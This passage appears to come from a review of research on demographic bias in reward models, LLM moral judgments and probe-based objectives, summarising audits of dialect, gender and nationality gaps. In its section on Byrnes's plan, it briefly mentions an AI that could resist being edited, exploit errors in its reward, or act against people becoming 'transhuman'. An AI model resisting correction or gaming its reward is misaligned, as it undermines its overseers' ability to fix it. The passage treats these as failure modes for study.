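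These reward models evaluate both responses together, whereas most score each response separately, so the effect may differ in size in other reward models. People also rarely begin legal advice by stating their gender, and Kumar and colleagues present the prefixes as a diagnostic tool, not as typical input.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language (AAL). The test used 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test set that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse reply. The prompts and replies were translated into AAL with rules that AAL speakers had checked. All 17 models scored mainstream English replies higher than their AAL translations, by 0.39 to 0.96 standard deviations when the prompt was in mainstream English and by 0.34 to 0.85 when it was in AAL. If the standard deviation is that of the paired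 differences, as is usual for this kind of test, the mainstream reply scored higher in roughly 63% to 80% of the comparisons with AAL prompts.

A system optimized against these scores would tend to answer everyone in mainstream English. This does not obviously harm AAL speakers. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot using AAL less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one using standard English. They argue that AAL speakers should decide what such systems do.

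The translations are a bigger problem for the result, because the reward models may have been penalizing stilted text. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated one set of the translation rules 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets. Nine models scored the AAL version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no significant difference. This test is also limited, because the texts came without prompts and look little like chatbot replies. Together, the two tests show that reward models score machine-translated AAL lower than the mainstream version, but they don't establish the same gap for AAL written by people.

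### Gaps between prompts

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten reward models on 1,200 reasoning problems in both standard English and African American Language (AAL), pairing both versions of each problem with the same correct answer. A model that judged only content would score both versions the same. Eight models showed a significant difference, with five scoring the standard English version higher and three the AAL version.

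Which dialect scored higher also depended on the task. Averaged over the models, programming problems scored 0.43 higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored 0.08 and 0.14 higher in AAL. Mathematics showed no significant difference. These effects were all small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The direction also depended on the starting model. Of two reward models from the research institute Ai2, the one that started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored standard English 0.41 higher, and the one that started from the instruction-tuned version scored AAL 0.19 higher.

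None of this shows that training would treat the two groups of users differently. The study scored only one answer per problem, so it cannot show whether dialect changes how much higher a good answer scores than a bad one. A shift that applies equally to every answer would cancel when answers to the same problem are compared, although in Demir and colleagues' study only part of the gap canceled.

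*The Dialect Tax* also reports a test of responses, and its result differs from that of Mire and colleagues. The test used word fragments as one-word answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. Fragments found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher than those found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". These are not counterfactual pairs, and "Calculate" is a poor answer for reasons unrelated to dialect.

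Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, instead studied groups that ask about different things, a case that counterfactual prompts don't cover. They treated eight academic disciplines as occupational groups and collected 2,000 papers from each. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the response was the paper's original abstract. They assumed that experts in every field write equally good abstracts, so a fair reward model should give each discipline the same average score.

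All eight reward models failed this test. In each model, the averages differed significantly for at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines. The models tended to agree on which disciplines scored higher. Five of the seven others had a correlation above 0.8 with Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, although one had a correlation of −0.74.

The size of the differences is harder to measure, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Song and colleagues divide the largest difference between disciplines by the model's average score and get figures from about 10% to 263%, but these percentages depend on where zero is set. If two groups average 1.0 and 1.2, the difference is 18% of the overall mean. Adding 10 to every score reduces it to 2% without changing the reward model's effect on training. Song and colleagues conclude that the best reward models are also the fairest, because the two highest-ranked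 models on RewardBench have the smallest percentages. A different statistic, which compares the variation between disciplines with the variation within them, ranks Nemotron second worst of the eight.

These differences would cancel in ordinary training, which never compares an economics abstract with a physics abstract for the same title. They would matter if a developer compared scores across prompts, for example by keeping only the training examples that score above a fixed cutoff. The developer would discard more examples from the lower-scoring disciplines, and the next model would learn less from those disciplines.

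### Unequal accuracy

A reward model can treat groups unequally by being worse at telling good responses from bad ones for one group, even if it favors neither group's responses. Mire and colleagues found this for African American Language (AAL). When they translated the prompt and both replies in RewardBench examples into AAL, all 17 reward models picked the better reply less often. Accuracy fell from about 78% to 74% on average. The drop was significant for 12 of the models, and the largest was 7 points.

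Some of the errors concerned safety. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. In mainstream English, one reward model scored a refusal higher than a reply that gave a PIN. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model preferred the reply with the PIN. Another prompt asked for help interpreting blood test results. A model favored a cautious reply in mainstream English, but it favored an enthusiastic offer to review the results when the replies were in African American Language (AAL). Mire and colleagues assume that translation does not change which reply is better, which seems reasonable in these cases but may not hold everywhere.

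With two candidate replies, a four-point drop in accuracy means four more wrong choices in every hundred. The harm can grow with stronger optimization. Suppose that reward and true quality are jointly normal, and that 78% and 74% are the accuracies on random pairs of the base policy's responses. The correlation between reward and quality is then about 0.77 for one group and 0.68 for the other. At 2 nats from the base policy, average quality rises by 1.54 standard deviations for the first group and 1.37 for the second. At 10 nats, the gains are 3.45 and 3.06. Both groups get better answers, but the difference between them grows from 0.17 to 0.38 standard deviations. RewardBench often pairs a strong model's reply with a weak model's, so its accuracies are only a rough guide to training outcomes.

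### Whose opinions the scores match

A reward model's scores can also match some groups' opinions more closely than others', even when no prompt or response mentions a group. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven reward models to score every answer choice in a set of opinion-survey questions. The study converted the scores to percentages by dividing exp(reward) for each choice by the sum of exp(reward) over all choices. These percentages are also the optimal policy at λ = 1 for a system that starts out giving each choice equally often. The study then compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States.

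The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they largely agreed on which groups they matched best. They most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups, so the study gives little evidence that all reward models rank ethnic groups the same way. Instructions to answer as a member of a particular group did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions.

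Elle's claim that two reward models with the same rankings would produce the same trained system is true for best-of-N, but under a KL penalty the sizes of the score differences matter too. With a penalty weight λ well below 1, the system would give the top-scoring choice almost every time, and it might match a different group best than it would at λ = 1.

The seven models differed much more on stereotypes. In one test item, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is "unknown" unless the text gives more information. On a large set of such items, two reward models tended to favor the stereotyped answer and two tended to favor "unknown". In a second test, where the models chose between sentences, some favored stereotyped sentences, while others were about equally likely to pick a stereotype, its opposite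 or an irrelevant sentence. These are differences in reward between responses, so training would act on them, but the result would depend on the developer's choice of reward model.

### Where the gaps come from

The strongest evidence that comparison data creates group gaps comes from Kumar and colleagues. Before any preference training, they prompted the underlying language models to choose the better of two responses. The patterns differed by model; Flan-T5-Large, for instance, ranked "white" above "hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on Reddit comparisons, the reward models converged on similar rankings. Across the four forums tested, they scored "I am a woman." above "I am a man.", and usually "black" above "hispanic" above "white".

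Training instead on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparison data, which contains machine-written replies, changed the direction of the bias. These reward models scored replies without any prefix highest, and usually scored "white" above "black". Kumar and colleagues suggest that a statement of identity looks unnatural in a machine-written reply. On Reddit, it may indicate relevant personal experience, which could explain why replies with any prefix scored higher there than replies without one.

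Mire and colleagues found little African American Language (AAL) in the reward models' training data. They consider this a plausible but partial explanation for the models' lower accuracy on AAL.

Some of the bias in comparison data may come from the people who label it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review earlier work showing that annotators' identities and beliefs affect which posts they label as toxic, and that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. They are also concerned that the judgments of raters who work under the same conditions may all shift in the same direction. The usual quality check, which looks for disagreement between raters, would then miss the problem. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not yet collected data. Outsiders would struggle to test it on existing datasets, which often lack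 reliable rater IDs and almost never record working conditions.

An auditor also cannot use a reward model's opinions to infer who its raters were. The opinions of the reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives* were closest to those of people with less formal education, contrary to what the earlier work on datasets would suggest.

The third source of bias is the language model on which the reward model is built. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models based on Meta's Llama with others based on Google's Gemma. The models ranked words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Compared with Gemma-based models, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The effect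 was about 0.4 standard deviations.

The same split appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words before any preference training. It also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical comparisons, and it was hard to remove with more data. The study shows that a reward model can inherit lasting value preferences from pretraining, but it did not examine whether gaps between demographic groups arise this way.

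There is some indirect evidence that group bias in reward models comes from pretraining. *The Dialect Tax* measured how well nine pretrained models predicted the same problems in both dialects. All nine did worse on AAL, by about 0.56 nats per token on average. If Ai2 trained its two 8B reward models on the same comparisons, the change of sign between them must also come from the starting model. Christian and colleagues found another possible trace of pretraining in 2025. Eight of the ten reward models they studied gave higher scores to more common English words, and five still did after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. This bias could lower the scores of names and terms that are rare in English text, although the study did not test this.

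Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the comparison data, while Christian, Thompson and colleagues stress pretraining. Both can be right, because comparison data may override the starting model's tendencies on features that affect the comparisons, such as statements about personal experience on Reddit, while leaving its other tendencies largely intact.

### From scores to behavior

None of these audits involved training a system against the reward models examined. Christian and colleagues say it is unclear how the biases they found interact with the base policy and the KL penalty.

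Some of the biases may never affect what a system writes. A chatbot will almost never answer "homosexuals" when someone asks for the greatest thing ever, so the low score for that answer may have no effect. The dialect gap may likewise have no effect on a system that never replies in African American Language (AAL). But the bias against "homosexuals" could matter a great deal if the system wrote stories, where it might include a gay character in some drafts and not in others.

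Effect sizes from an audit also cannot be used directly in the formulas for amplification. Those formulas use the strength of optimization and the score gap between groups, measured relative to the spread of scores among the system's own responses to one prompt. Mire and colleagues' effect sizes reflect variation across RewardBench examples. To predict the effect of training, an auditor would sample responses from the base policy, change only the group in each one, score both versions under the same prompt, and divide the difference by the spread of scores for that prompt.

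The audits used only reward models open to outside researchers, some several years old, and Elle notes that closed commercial systems may behave differently. A low score for a group term might also reflect a judgment about relevance, safety or style, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### When the direction changes

The audited reward models did not consistently favor the same groups, so it is hard to predict who would lose from optimization without examining the particular model. The direction of the bias changed with the task in *The Dialect Tax*, with the training data in Kumar and colleagues' study, and with the source of the text in Mire and colleagues'. The bias also did not always match familiar prejudices, since the Reddit-trained models favored women over men and Black people over white people.

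Some biases had a consistent direction in narrower settings. All 17 of Mire and colleagues' reward models scored mainstream replies above translated ones, and the Reddit-trained models had gender bias in the same direction across different architectures. Developers who share datasets may therefore end up with reward models that share a bias, even if reward models in general do not.

Optimization can amplify bias even when reward models differ in their biases, because a developer typically optimizes against one signal. If a bias changes direction from task to task, optimization can also amplify it within each task. Suppose a signal scores men 0.1 higher for engineering scholarships and women 0.1 higher for nursing scholarships, and the candidates are otherwise equal. At λ = 0.05, starting from an even split, the optimal policy gives 88% of the engineering scholarships to men and 88% of the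 nursing scholarships to women. If there are equal numbers of both scholarships, men and women receive the same number overall, and an auditor who checked only the total would find no bias.

If the direction instead varied from prompt to prompt without a pattern, optimization would make individual decisions more arbitrary but would not consistently disadvantage either group. Both situations can produce an average near zero. To tell them apart, an auditor has to test many prompts within each task and check whether the direction stays the same.

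## Audits of moral classifiers and of models' moral judgments

Auditors can test for moral bias more directly in moral classifiers than in reward models, because they can ask a classifier whether a claim or action is fair and then change only the person involved. Most recent audits of this kind prompt general language models for a moral verdict. If a developer uses those verdicts as rewards, the model becomes a learned moral reward signal.

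### Fairness verdicts by gender and pronoun

*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) tested nine models on sentences from ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios labeled by crowdworkers. The researchers took 550 sentences, half making a fair claim, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", and half making an unfair one. They prepared 27 versions of each, varying the grammatical person, number and gender, for a total of 14,850. They told the models, which included Grok 4 Fast, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 27B and several Llama models, to answer 1 for fair or 0 for unfair.

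All nine models called claims fair less often for men than for women. The difference ranged from 2.4 percentage points in the smallest DeepSeek model to 14 points in Gemma 2 27B. Most models called non-binary people's claims fair even more often than women's. GPT-4o mini called them fair 9.8 points more often than men's, and Grok 4 Fast 29.5 points more often. The paper gives the same 29.5-point figure for Llama 3.1 8B, so one of the two may be a copying error.

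The comparison between women and men also has fewer confounds. A third-person sentence about a man uses only "he", while the non-binary version adds "a non-binary person", so part of the effect may come from stating an identity at all. Fernandes and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that texts about non-binary people often discuss equality and justice and that this association influences models' verdicts.

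Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of bias. GPT-4o mini was only 4.4 points less accurate for non-binary people than for men. Half the claims are fair, so this gap and the 9.8-point difference together imply that the model accepted unfair claims about 14 points more often for non-binary people, and fair claims about 5 points more often.

Every model also judged claims about a third person fair more often than the same claims addressed to "you", by 36 points in Llama 3.2 3B. A change of pronoun has no moral meaning, yet it can shift verdicts more than gender does.

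### Sacrificial dilemmas and hidden identities

The leniency toward women also appears in other tasks, though not in every model. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) reviews earlier work in which Bajaj and colleagues gave models pairs of stories that differed in the protagonist's gender. Models judged the female character more favorably in 68% to 85% of cases, depending on the model.

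Bolzoni and Capraro then asked ten newer models whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered each version 50 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-5.5 averaged 6.10 for abusing a man and 1.04 for abusing a woman. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 7 every time for torturing a man or a woman and for abusing a man, but averaged 1.48 for abusing a woman. The gap between the answers for men and women was significant only for abuse in Grok 4.1 Fast and only for torture in Mistral Small 4.

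Three models showed no gap. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. These results don't rule out a gap in the underlying probabilities. A model that always picks the same end of the scale may still assign that answer a different probability from one prompt to the next, and a developer could use those probabilities as a finer-grained score.

Audits usually state the person's identity outright, which may itself affect the result. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas and conveyed the same identities either as labels or as the solution to a logic puzzle. Compared with a version that gave no identity, labels shifted decisions in favor of women and non-binary people by about 3 points on average and hardly shifted them for men. When models had to solve the hardest puzzles, decisions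 that harmed the person described rose by 4.4 points, while decisions that benefited the person rose by 0.9. The average effect turned negative for all three genders. Almost all the models solved more than 93% of these puzzles, so misidentifying the person cannot explain much of the change.

Every racial group also fared worse, so the study is mainly about how labels change a model's treatment of people in general. Still, it suggests that some of the leniency in other audits depends on explicit labels. A developer who optimized against the same model on realistic text, where names and circumstances imply identity, might see a different gap than the audit measured.

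### Basic rights for every identity

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a moral classifier trained on 1.7 million everyday judgments, and described the team's own audit for identity bias, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR). The audit combines 38 statements about rights, which a fair classifier should affirm for everyone, with 213 identities, from "women" to "homeless people", for a total of 8,094 statements.

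Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, included examples about social bias that were meant to reduce prejudice, but training on them did not eliminate bias, according to Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. The Delphi team released a public demo and collected new annotations for a version called Delphi+. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), an outside study, probed the public system for general ethical principles and related its answers to statistics on the annotators' gender, age, education and socioeconomic status.

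Alizadeh and colleagues reran the rights test, which they call UDHR-Demographics, on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The pretrained versions gave the wrong answer in 11.97% of cases on average, and the chatbot versions in 9.85%. A method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) reduced the rate to 4.1%. ICM uses no human labels. It searches for true-or-false labels that do not contradict one another and that the pretrained model can each predict well from the others. Part of the improvement may arise because a model that has affirmed a right for one group probably becomes more likely to affirm it for the next.

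Of the 12 identity categories, ICM helped most with appearance, continent of origin, race and ethnicity, and socioeconomic status, where it cut errors by more than 60% across the models. It helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. Countries make up 67 of the 213 identities, so they account for almost a third of the weight in the overall error rate.

Estimating the group gap δ requires comparing individual groups on the same right. An overall error rate is not enough, because a model that denied the same 12% of rights to every group would have a 12% error rate and no gap. Error rates by category are also insufficient, because "race and ethnicity" combines white, Black, Asian and many other identities.

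Errors also depended on wording, falling substantially in all four models when the statements said that people *should have* a right rather than that they *have* it. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias. The original wording is also ambiguous, since a model could reject "homeless people are equal before the law" as a description of the world and still accept that they should be equal. Some of the errors may therefore be factual judgments, so a developer who wanted a moral signal would do better to use the "should" wording.

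### How models trade one life against another

Some researchers have tried to measure how many lives in one group a model would exchange for a life in another. Mazeika and colleagues did so in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from two countries. They fitted a utility to each outcome so that the differences in utility predicted the choices as well as possible. For each group X, they then fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

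U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

The exchange rate is how many people must be saved in one group to equal the utility of saving one person in another. GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life.

That ratio can be large either because the model strongly favors a group or because its choices barely depend on how many people are saved. If the slope a is the same for both groups, the number of X lives equal to one Y life is exp((b_Y − b_X)/a), which has the same form as the odds multiplier exp(δ/λ). A difference in utility of 0.23 gives a ratio of about 1.3 to 1 when a = 1, but 10 to 1 when a = 0.1.

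Later replications found large differences between models. *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (2025), an openly political post by the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium, applied the method to models available in October 2025, without letting them reason first. GPT-5's choices implied roughly equal values for all racial groups except white people, whose lives counted for about a twentieth as much. Most models also favored women's lives over men's, by ratios from about 3:2 in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 12:1 in GPT-5 Nano. Grok 4 Fast weighted lives almost equally across both race and sex. Rankings of countries varied widely between models, and GPT-5 weighted countries almost equally.

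The same replication gives reasons to doubt the exact ratios. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, white lives counted for far less than others in questions about curing terminal illness, but for about half as much in questions about years of healthy life. The fitted utilities for GPT-5 Nano even implied a preference for more Chinese deaths over fewer.

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell object to forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and its answers ranked the countries. When they added a midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair. The original prompt is also ambiguous. The model is asked which of two observations about the world it would prefer, but it isn't told that choosing one group means letting the other die, so it could treat the question as a choice between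 two pieces of news.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) used five models and 50 outcomes to test whether the values stay the same when the model is doing something else, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The ranking of outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The ratio between two outcomes' utilities was much less stable. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The ranking of lives from different regions was among the least stable results.

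These criticisms weaken the claim that a model assigns a fixed value to each nationality. They are weaker evidence that its scores would be safe to optimize, because an optimizer has no neutral option and can still turn a near-tie into a firm choice. The instability also makes the result harder to predict, since training in one context might favor a different country from the one an audit identified in another.

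### Moral classifiers as training objectives

Developers have used moral classifiers to steer systems since at least 2021. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) introduced 25 text adventure games with annotations marking the morality of the player's actions. The researchers used a language model with some knowledge of ethics to steer a game-playing agent, which then behaved more morally without doing worse at the games. Jiang and colleagues' story generator similarly selected sentences by their Delphi scores.

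Alizadeh and colleagues provide a newer case that is closer to how developers train chatbots. They used ICM, which needs no human labels, to label 4,000 examples from the Norm Bank and trained a first reward model on them. That model labeled the rest of the roughly 199,000 examples, and they trained the final reward model on the full set. Its accuracy on held-out moral judgments was about 71% to 75%, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. They then trained one policy against each of these two reward models for 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The policy trained against the ICM-based reward model won 71.7% of direct comparisons with the other.

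This experiment comes close to testing the full argument about amplification, because it optimizes a language model against an explicitly moral signal. But it does not compare how each policy treated different groups before and after training. The low error rate on the rights test cannot replace that comparison, because it applies to labels that ICM produced directly, while the policy learned from a reward model trained mostly on another model's labels. That reward model was wrong on about a quarter or more of the test cases, and nobody has shown whether its errors depended on identity.

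### Noise and directional gaps

The gender differences may only reflect models' general sensitivity to wording, since changing "she" to "you" can move a verdict by 36 points. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) give this objection some support in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They took moral questions and added short anecdotes that had no bearing on the right answer, such as a description of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. In clear-cut dilemmas, unpleasant anecdotes lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30 points on average. On Norm Bank questions, they raised Qwen3-4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" by more than 20 points.

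Both shifts are larger than the gap between women and men in any of Fernandes and colleagues' models. Some of the effect in Llama came from adding any text at all, since it made fewer moral choices even after neutral and pleasant anecdotes. The larger GPT-4.1 showed no significant change on the Norm Bank questions, so stronger models may be less sensitive to distractors. But GPT-5.5 still had a very large gender gap in Bolzoni and Capraro's dilemmas. This comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different models and tasks, but it does not fit well with the idea that gender gaps are merely noise.

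Under optimization, the size of a shift also matters less than whether it keeps the same direction across prompts. Suppose a system chooses between a person from group A and a person from group B on many prompts, and the base policy picks each half the time. The signal favors A by 0.1 on average, but the gap varies across prompts, following a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. As λ approaches zero, the optimal policy comes to always pick the higher-scoring person, so A's share approaches the fraction of prompts on which A scores higher.

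| Variation between prompts (τ) | A's share at λ = 0.1 | A's share as λ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 58% |
| 1 | 54% | 54% |

Variation between prompts therefore limits how much optimization can amplify an average gap. If the average gap were zero, A's share would stay at 50% in every row, no matter how sensitive the signal was to wording.

This protection depends on the kind of noise. In the table, a given prompt always produces the same gap, so the policy can learn a different choice for each prompt. If the signal instead gave the same pair a new random score each time, those errors would average out over training, and the first row would be the better guide even if the signal looked very noisy in an audit.

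Distractors can also make verdicts systematically harsher for one group than for another. In Shaw and colleagues' study, unpleasant anecdotes generally made verdicts harsher, and pleasant ones often made them more lenient. If cases involving one group more often mention illness, debt or crime, a signal with this weakness will give that group harsher verdicts on average. Counterfactual pairs would not reveal this gap because they keep the rest of the story the same.

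Framing effects can be similarly consistent. Trhlik and colleagues found that, compared with its own average, each of the five models ranked countries in the Global South higher when writing a video-blog script and countries in the Global North higher when given no context. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question. A developer who scores every response with the same prompt template would apply the same bias throughout training, even if a different template would have reversed it.

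The best evidence in these audits for a directional gap is that all nine of Fernandes and colleagues' models favored women over men. If a coin toss decided which gender each model favored, all nine would agree about 0.4% of the time. The models probably learned from overlapping data, so they are not nine independent tests, but shared data would itself be a source of consistent bias. The average differences do not show how much the gap varies from sentence to sentence, which an auditor would need to know to predict how far optimization could amplify it.

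## Using a model's internal concept of goodness as the objective

Moral classifiers and reward models learn what is good from human judgments collected to train them. A language model also learns ideas about goodness from ordinary text, and some researchers have proposed using one of those ideas as the objective. A developer would find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as "human flourishing" and make the system value whatever triggers it. The amount of bias in the result would depend on what else triggers that activity.

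### Byrnes's plan for mediocre alignment

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn much as brains do, made such a proposal in 2023. He called it a plan for "mediocre" alignment because he could not say whether it would lead to a good future, though he knew of no better plan. John Wentworth had made a similar proposal in 2022.

The plan assumes a type of AI that does not exist yet. This system has a world model, which holds its concepts and beliefs, and a separate value function, which gives every thought a *valence*, a number that measures how appealing the thought is. The system decides what to do by thinking of possible actions and noticing their valence. As a simplification, Byrnes treats the valence of a thought as a weighted average of the valences of its parts. If "the moon" suddenly gained a high valence, moon posters and trips to the moon would become appealing.

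The plan has these steps:

1. Train the system until it has a concept of human flourishing. It will need one to understand people who use the phrase.
2. Find the activity that corresponds to the concept, for example by recording what happens inside the system when someone in a video says the words.
3. Study when else that activity occurs and what it connects to, to confirm that it is the intended concept.
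4. Edit the value function so that this activity has a very high valence, and perhaps set everything else to zero.
5. Let useful habits regain some value, since a system that valued nothing else might neglect to recharge its batteries.
6. Stop the system from updating its desires, or at least ensure that this one never fades and that no other desire can rival it. Byrnes added this step later.

Byrnes's simplification shows how demographic bias could enter, though he does not discuss such bias. If only one concept has any valence, the system ranks plans by how strongly they activate that concept, and Byrnes's proposal includes no equivalent of a KL penalty. Suppose two plans for a clinic are equally useful, but the one for a mostly white town activates the concept at 0.82 and the one for a mostly Black town at 0.80. The system picks the mostly white town, and does the same whenever a similar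 choice comes up.

Byrnes lists several ways the plan could fail. Step 2 might find the concept of someone *saying* "human flourishing" instead of the concept of flourishing itself. The edit has to come after the system has learned the concept but before it can resist being edited. The habits from step 5 could become goals that compete with flourishing. The system might also try to stop people from becoming "transhuman", because transhuman lives would match the concept poorly. This last failure is the closest on his list to a gap between demographic groups. By the same logic, the system could undervalue any group whose way of life its training text rarely describes as flourishing.

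He rejects a common worry that the system would trick itself into believing that people were flourishing. The system would judge any plan to do this by its current values, and the plan would score badly.

Byrnes has since become more pessimistic, mainly because concepts change as a system learns. The ideas that make up "human flourishing" may diverge in new situations, and nobody would control which of them the system kept. He argues that people tend to overlook this problem because they judge what counts as flourishing by their own moral reactions. An AI without human-like social instincts would have only its learned associations to rely on, and some of its answers could look like blatant mistakes. Others reply that current language models already extend human moral judgments to new cases quite well.

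Step 6 also involves a trade-off. A system that keeps updating its desires tends to learn to exploit errors in its reward, but if it stops updating them, further training would not correct any that favor one group.

Current language models have no separate value function to edit, and Byrnes says the plan probably has little relevance to very different kinds of AI. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to fit a goodness probe to its hidden states and use the probe's score as a reward.

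### Would the concept be less biased than labels?

There are good reasons to expect less bias from this objective. A language model's training text comes from far more people than any group of annotators, and it includes laws, histories and arguments that condemn discrimination. A probe also needs few labels. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* used 32 pairs of sentences to fit each of its moral probes, which is a tiny fraction of the data behind Delphi and few enough for a developer to check by hand for signs of prejudice.

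The concept of flourishing may also include fairness. If a plan that gives everything to one group activates the concept less strongly than a plan that helps both groups, the objective has something like diminishing returns to helping one group, which would limit the effect of a slight preference for that group.

The argument against using this concept as the objective is that the same training text also contains prejudice. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) tested early language models, including BERT and GPT-2, for biased associations with social groups. It found racial bias in associations with pleasantness, competence and likability, and gender bias in associations with competence and likability but not pleasantness. It also supported earlier evidence that bias in training text tends to carry over into a model's representations.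 Fernandes and colleagues similarly suspect that the gender differences in models' stated verdicts come from training. The models tested in 2019 were small by current standards, but the results suggest that the difference in a probe's scores between groups could depend on which sense of "good" the probe detects.

A model's values may also be organized differently from people's. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found directions for different human values inside a language model. Values that psychologists group together tended to have similar directions, but some relationships conflicted with the human pattern.

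A model can associate a group with bad things and also represent prejudice as wrong. Representing prejudice as wrong reduces bias only if it affects the scores of individual responses. A probe scores one text at a time, and a lukewarm reference letter for a woman doesn't show that the same model would have written a warmer one for a man. The probe might miss this difference even if it gives openly sexist letters low scores.

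### What a goodness direction picks up

Byrnes worried that a search for the concept might find the words instead, and Liga and colleagues measured a case of this. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many separate features, to look for features that respond to moral prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, one set of 91 such features had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. Changing the last word of the neutral prompts to "morally" raised their average to 0.096, and changing the last word of the moral prompts to "typically" lowered theirs to 0.007. The features were mostly detecting the word "morally", so a system that optimized for them might learn to use moral vocabulary.

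The same study found that models do have a general mechanism for evaluation. In each of 14 models, the researchers identified the ten attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) most closely tied to moral verdicts. These heads made about the same proportional contribution when the model judged prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. On ordinary moral scenarios, removing them eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference in how acceptable and unacceptable actions were judged, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

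The models could still tell the standards apart. When asked which kind of matter a case was, they favored the human annotators' answer on 81% to 92% of prompts. A developer could therefore try to isolate the moral part. A probe that read the general mechanism instead might penalize a group whose manners or tastes the training text disparages, though nobody has tested this.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* measured how much moral concepts have in common by fitting separate probes for care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity and comparing their directions. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In a model with about a billion parameters, the average similarity was 0.26 between the moral directions and 0.013 between the directions for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic.

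The moral directions therefore share only a weak component. The average of all six would have a similarity of only about 0.62 to each. The choice of examples would also matter. The directions for care and authority had a similarity of 0.19, so a probe fitted only to examples of care would largely ignore authority, and its scores would suit people who give authority little moral weight.

These probes would make poor rewards as they stand, because they separate moral text from neutral text rather than good from bad. A vivid account of cruelty could score higher than a weather report. The study also did not test whether the shared component is simply emotional tone. Its comparison shows that a common direction can easily arise by accident. When six non-moral concepts were contrasted with the same set of neutral sentences, their average similarity rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral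 concepts.

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, tested whether 23 models organize moral concepts as people do. They averaged the hidden states for typical examples of care and for typical examples of harm. If a model treated the two as opposites, the averages should point in opposite directions, but they pointed in broadly similar directions in 18 of the 23 models. The averages for sanctity and degradation pointed in opposite directions in every model.

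The researchers then fitted linear probes to predict how strongly crowdworkers associated each action with ten moral categories. The best overall R² was 0.26, so the probe explained about a quarter of the variation in new examples. For care and harm, the best R² was 0.34. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the labels, since a single crowdworker provided each one. The task was also harder than separating good from bad, because the probe had to recover both the category and the strength of the association.

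A higher R² would not rule out demographic bias. If two groups are equally common, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between their average scores accounts for only 1% of the variation in scores. A probe could match human judgments almost perfectly and still have a gap that size, which strong optimization could amplify considerably.

### Value entanglement

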